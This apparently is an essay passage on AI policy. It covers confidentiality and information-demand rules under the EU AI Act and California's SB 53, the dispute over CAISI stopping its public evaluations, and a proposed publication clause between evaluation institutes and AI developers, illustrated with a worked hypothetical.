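Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and other authorities to protect trade secrets and source code they receive under the Act. They may request only data that is strictly necessary, and must delete it once they no longer need it. People can ask for documents under the EU's separate access law, but the Commission can withhold them to protect commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

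California's SB 53 exempts developers' incident reports, and their summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, from the state's public records law. The state's Office of Emergency Services can still send these documents to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. From 2027, the office must also publish an anonymised annual summary of the incidents. The exemption covers only the reports described in the law, so a developer that volunteers a training-start notice to California would need another exemption to keep it confidential.

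### When a regulator can demand answers

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can demand the documents that the Act requires a company to keep, and anything else it needs to check compliance. It must explain the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify what it wants and set a deadline. A company that refuses, or supplies false or incomplete information, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission sent its first requests in August 2026, when its enforcement powers began.

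A legal demand for information is useful when a company has a reason to withhold it. If the Commission asks for every serious incident in the past year, the company can't lawfully send only the ones it handled well. But its lawyers will probably answer only what the Commission asked. UK AISI's weekly meetings with OpenAI let engineers discuss half-understood problems, which no official could have described precisely enough in a demand. A regulator can hold such meetings too, but engineers will probably be less open in them.

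The Commission would struggle to share what it collects with institutes abroad. Article 78 allows it to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a suitable confidentiality arrangement. UK AISI isn't a regulator, so it may not qualify even if Britain signs such an arrangement.

### The argument over secrecy

Confidentiality encourages companies to report problems while they are still unsure of the cause. It also keeps test questions that are still in use out of training data. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that classifying a benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. But she points out that the order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor.

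Secrecy can also make published results misleading. Suppose an institute evaluates ten models and finds serious faults in four. If developers let it publish all six good results but only one of the bad ones, readers will see faults in one model out of seven, or 14%, when the true figure is 40%. If the institute publishes nothing, readers can't tell whether its testing is careful.

CAISI stopped reporting publicly in June 2026. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the executive order. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. She said that the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was protecting Americans while promoting innovation.

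Republican Senator Ted Budd responded on 26 June in his *CAISI Letter* (2026), asking the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" and arguing that open findings help other researchers. He also praised CAISI's public reports on weaknesses in Chinese models, which help American businesses decide what to use. OpenAI had already called for a stronger CAISI with more resources. These replies suggest that the pressure for silence came mainly from the government, at least in public, since a leading developer wanted CAISI to do more.

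The reported halt was supposed to last only while officials implemented the order. They finished the framework by August, but the institute was still not publishing in November, according to the Associated Press. In August, members of Congress had begun asking why. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about the institute. Transformer noted in July that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published model documentation listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. Outsiders can't tell whether CAISI found any and kept them private.

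The case for secrecy is much stronger for a company's files than for the government's rules. An engineer won't become less candid because the public knows how long a review lasts or how a company can appeal. Publishing the rules would also let smaller developers decide whether to take part. People with very different politics have objected to the secrecy. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer in the case, told Marcus that secret terms were "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worries about excessive regulation, called the process a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" in comments reported by Nolan. The White House argues that some national security tests must stay secret. That is reasonable for the tests, but it isn't a reason to keep the appeal procedure secret, if there is one.

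### A model publication clause

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines an OpenAI proposal that would let developers redact their safety reports to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information. She warns that these categories could cover almost anything, and recommends an adjudicator for disputes and a complete copy for a regulator. An agreement between an institute and a developer could adapt both ideas:

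1. The institute may publish its methods and findings. It first gives the developer 15 working days to comment on a draft.
2. The developer may request the removal of a detail only if publishing it would help someone cause serious harm, reveal a specific trade secret or identify a private person. It may not object to a finding because it is unfavourable.
3. If they disagree about a removal, an adjudicator whom both sides chose at signing decides within 10 working days. The institute may publish the rest in the meantime.
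4. The published report marks each removal and gives the reason. The institute files a complete copy with a named oversight body.
5. These terms continue to apply to any test that began before either side withdrew.

Suppose an institute sends 300 dangerous prompts to a new model and judges 24 of the answers (8%) usable. The developer replies that 15 of the 24 contain mistakes that would make them fail, and that the true figure is therefore 9 out of 300, or 3%. It asks the institute to delete the 8% figure, the description of an encoding trick that still defeats the safeguards, and the exact score at which its classifier blocks a prompt.

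The institute keeps the 8% figure because it reveals no secret and the developer's real complaint is that it's wrong. The institute removes the encoding trick, which would help attackers. It wants to keep the classifier score because it could help readers understand the failures, so the adjudicator decides whether the score stays. The institute publishes everything else while it waits for the decision.

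But the adjudicator rules only on removals, so nobody has settled whether the 15 answers would work. The clause needs another sentence: "If the developer disputes a result, the report gives both figures, and an independent expert grades the disputed answers." If the expert decides that five of the 15 are usable, the total becomes 14 out of 300, or about 4.7%. This would show readers that the institute had graded too strictly and the developer too generously.

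The comment period could also delay publication until after the model's release. If the developer releases the model eight working days after receiving the draft, customers will use it for seven more working days before the institute can publish. Adding this sentence to the agreement would prevent the delay: "The comment period ends on the day of release if that comes first."

Even the improved clause could not have prevented the halt at CAISI, because an agreement with a developer doesn't bind the White House. The complete copy would help if the oversight body were a congressional committee whose members had the necessary clearances. The agreement could also let the developer publish the institute's unclassified findings after 60 days of silence, provided it publishes the unfavorable findings as well as the favorable ones. A legal duty to publish would be stronger than either measure, since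 officials couldn't lawfully suspend it without going back to Congress.
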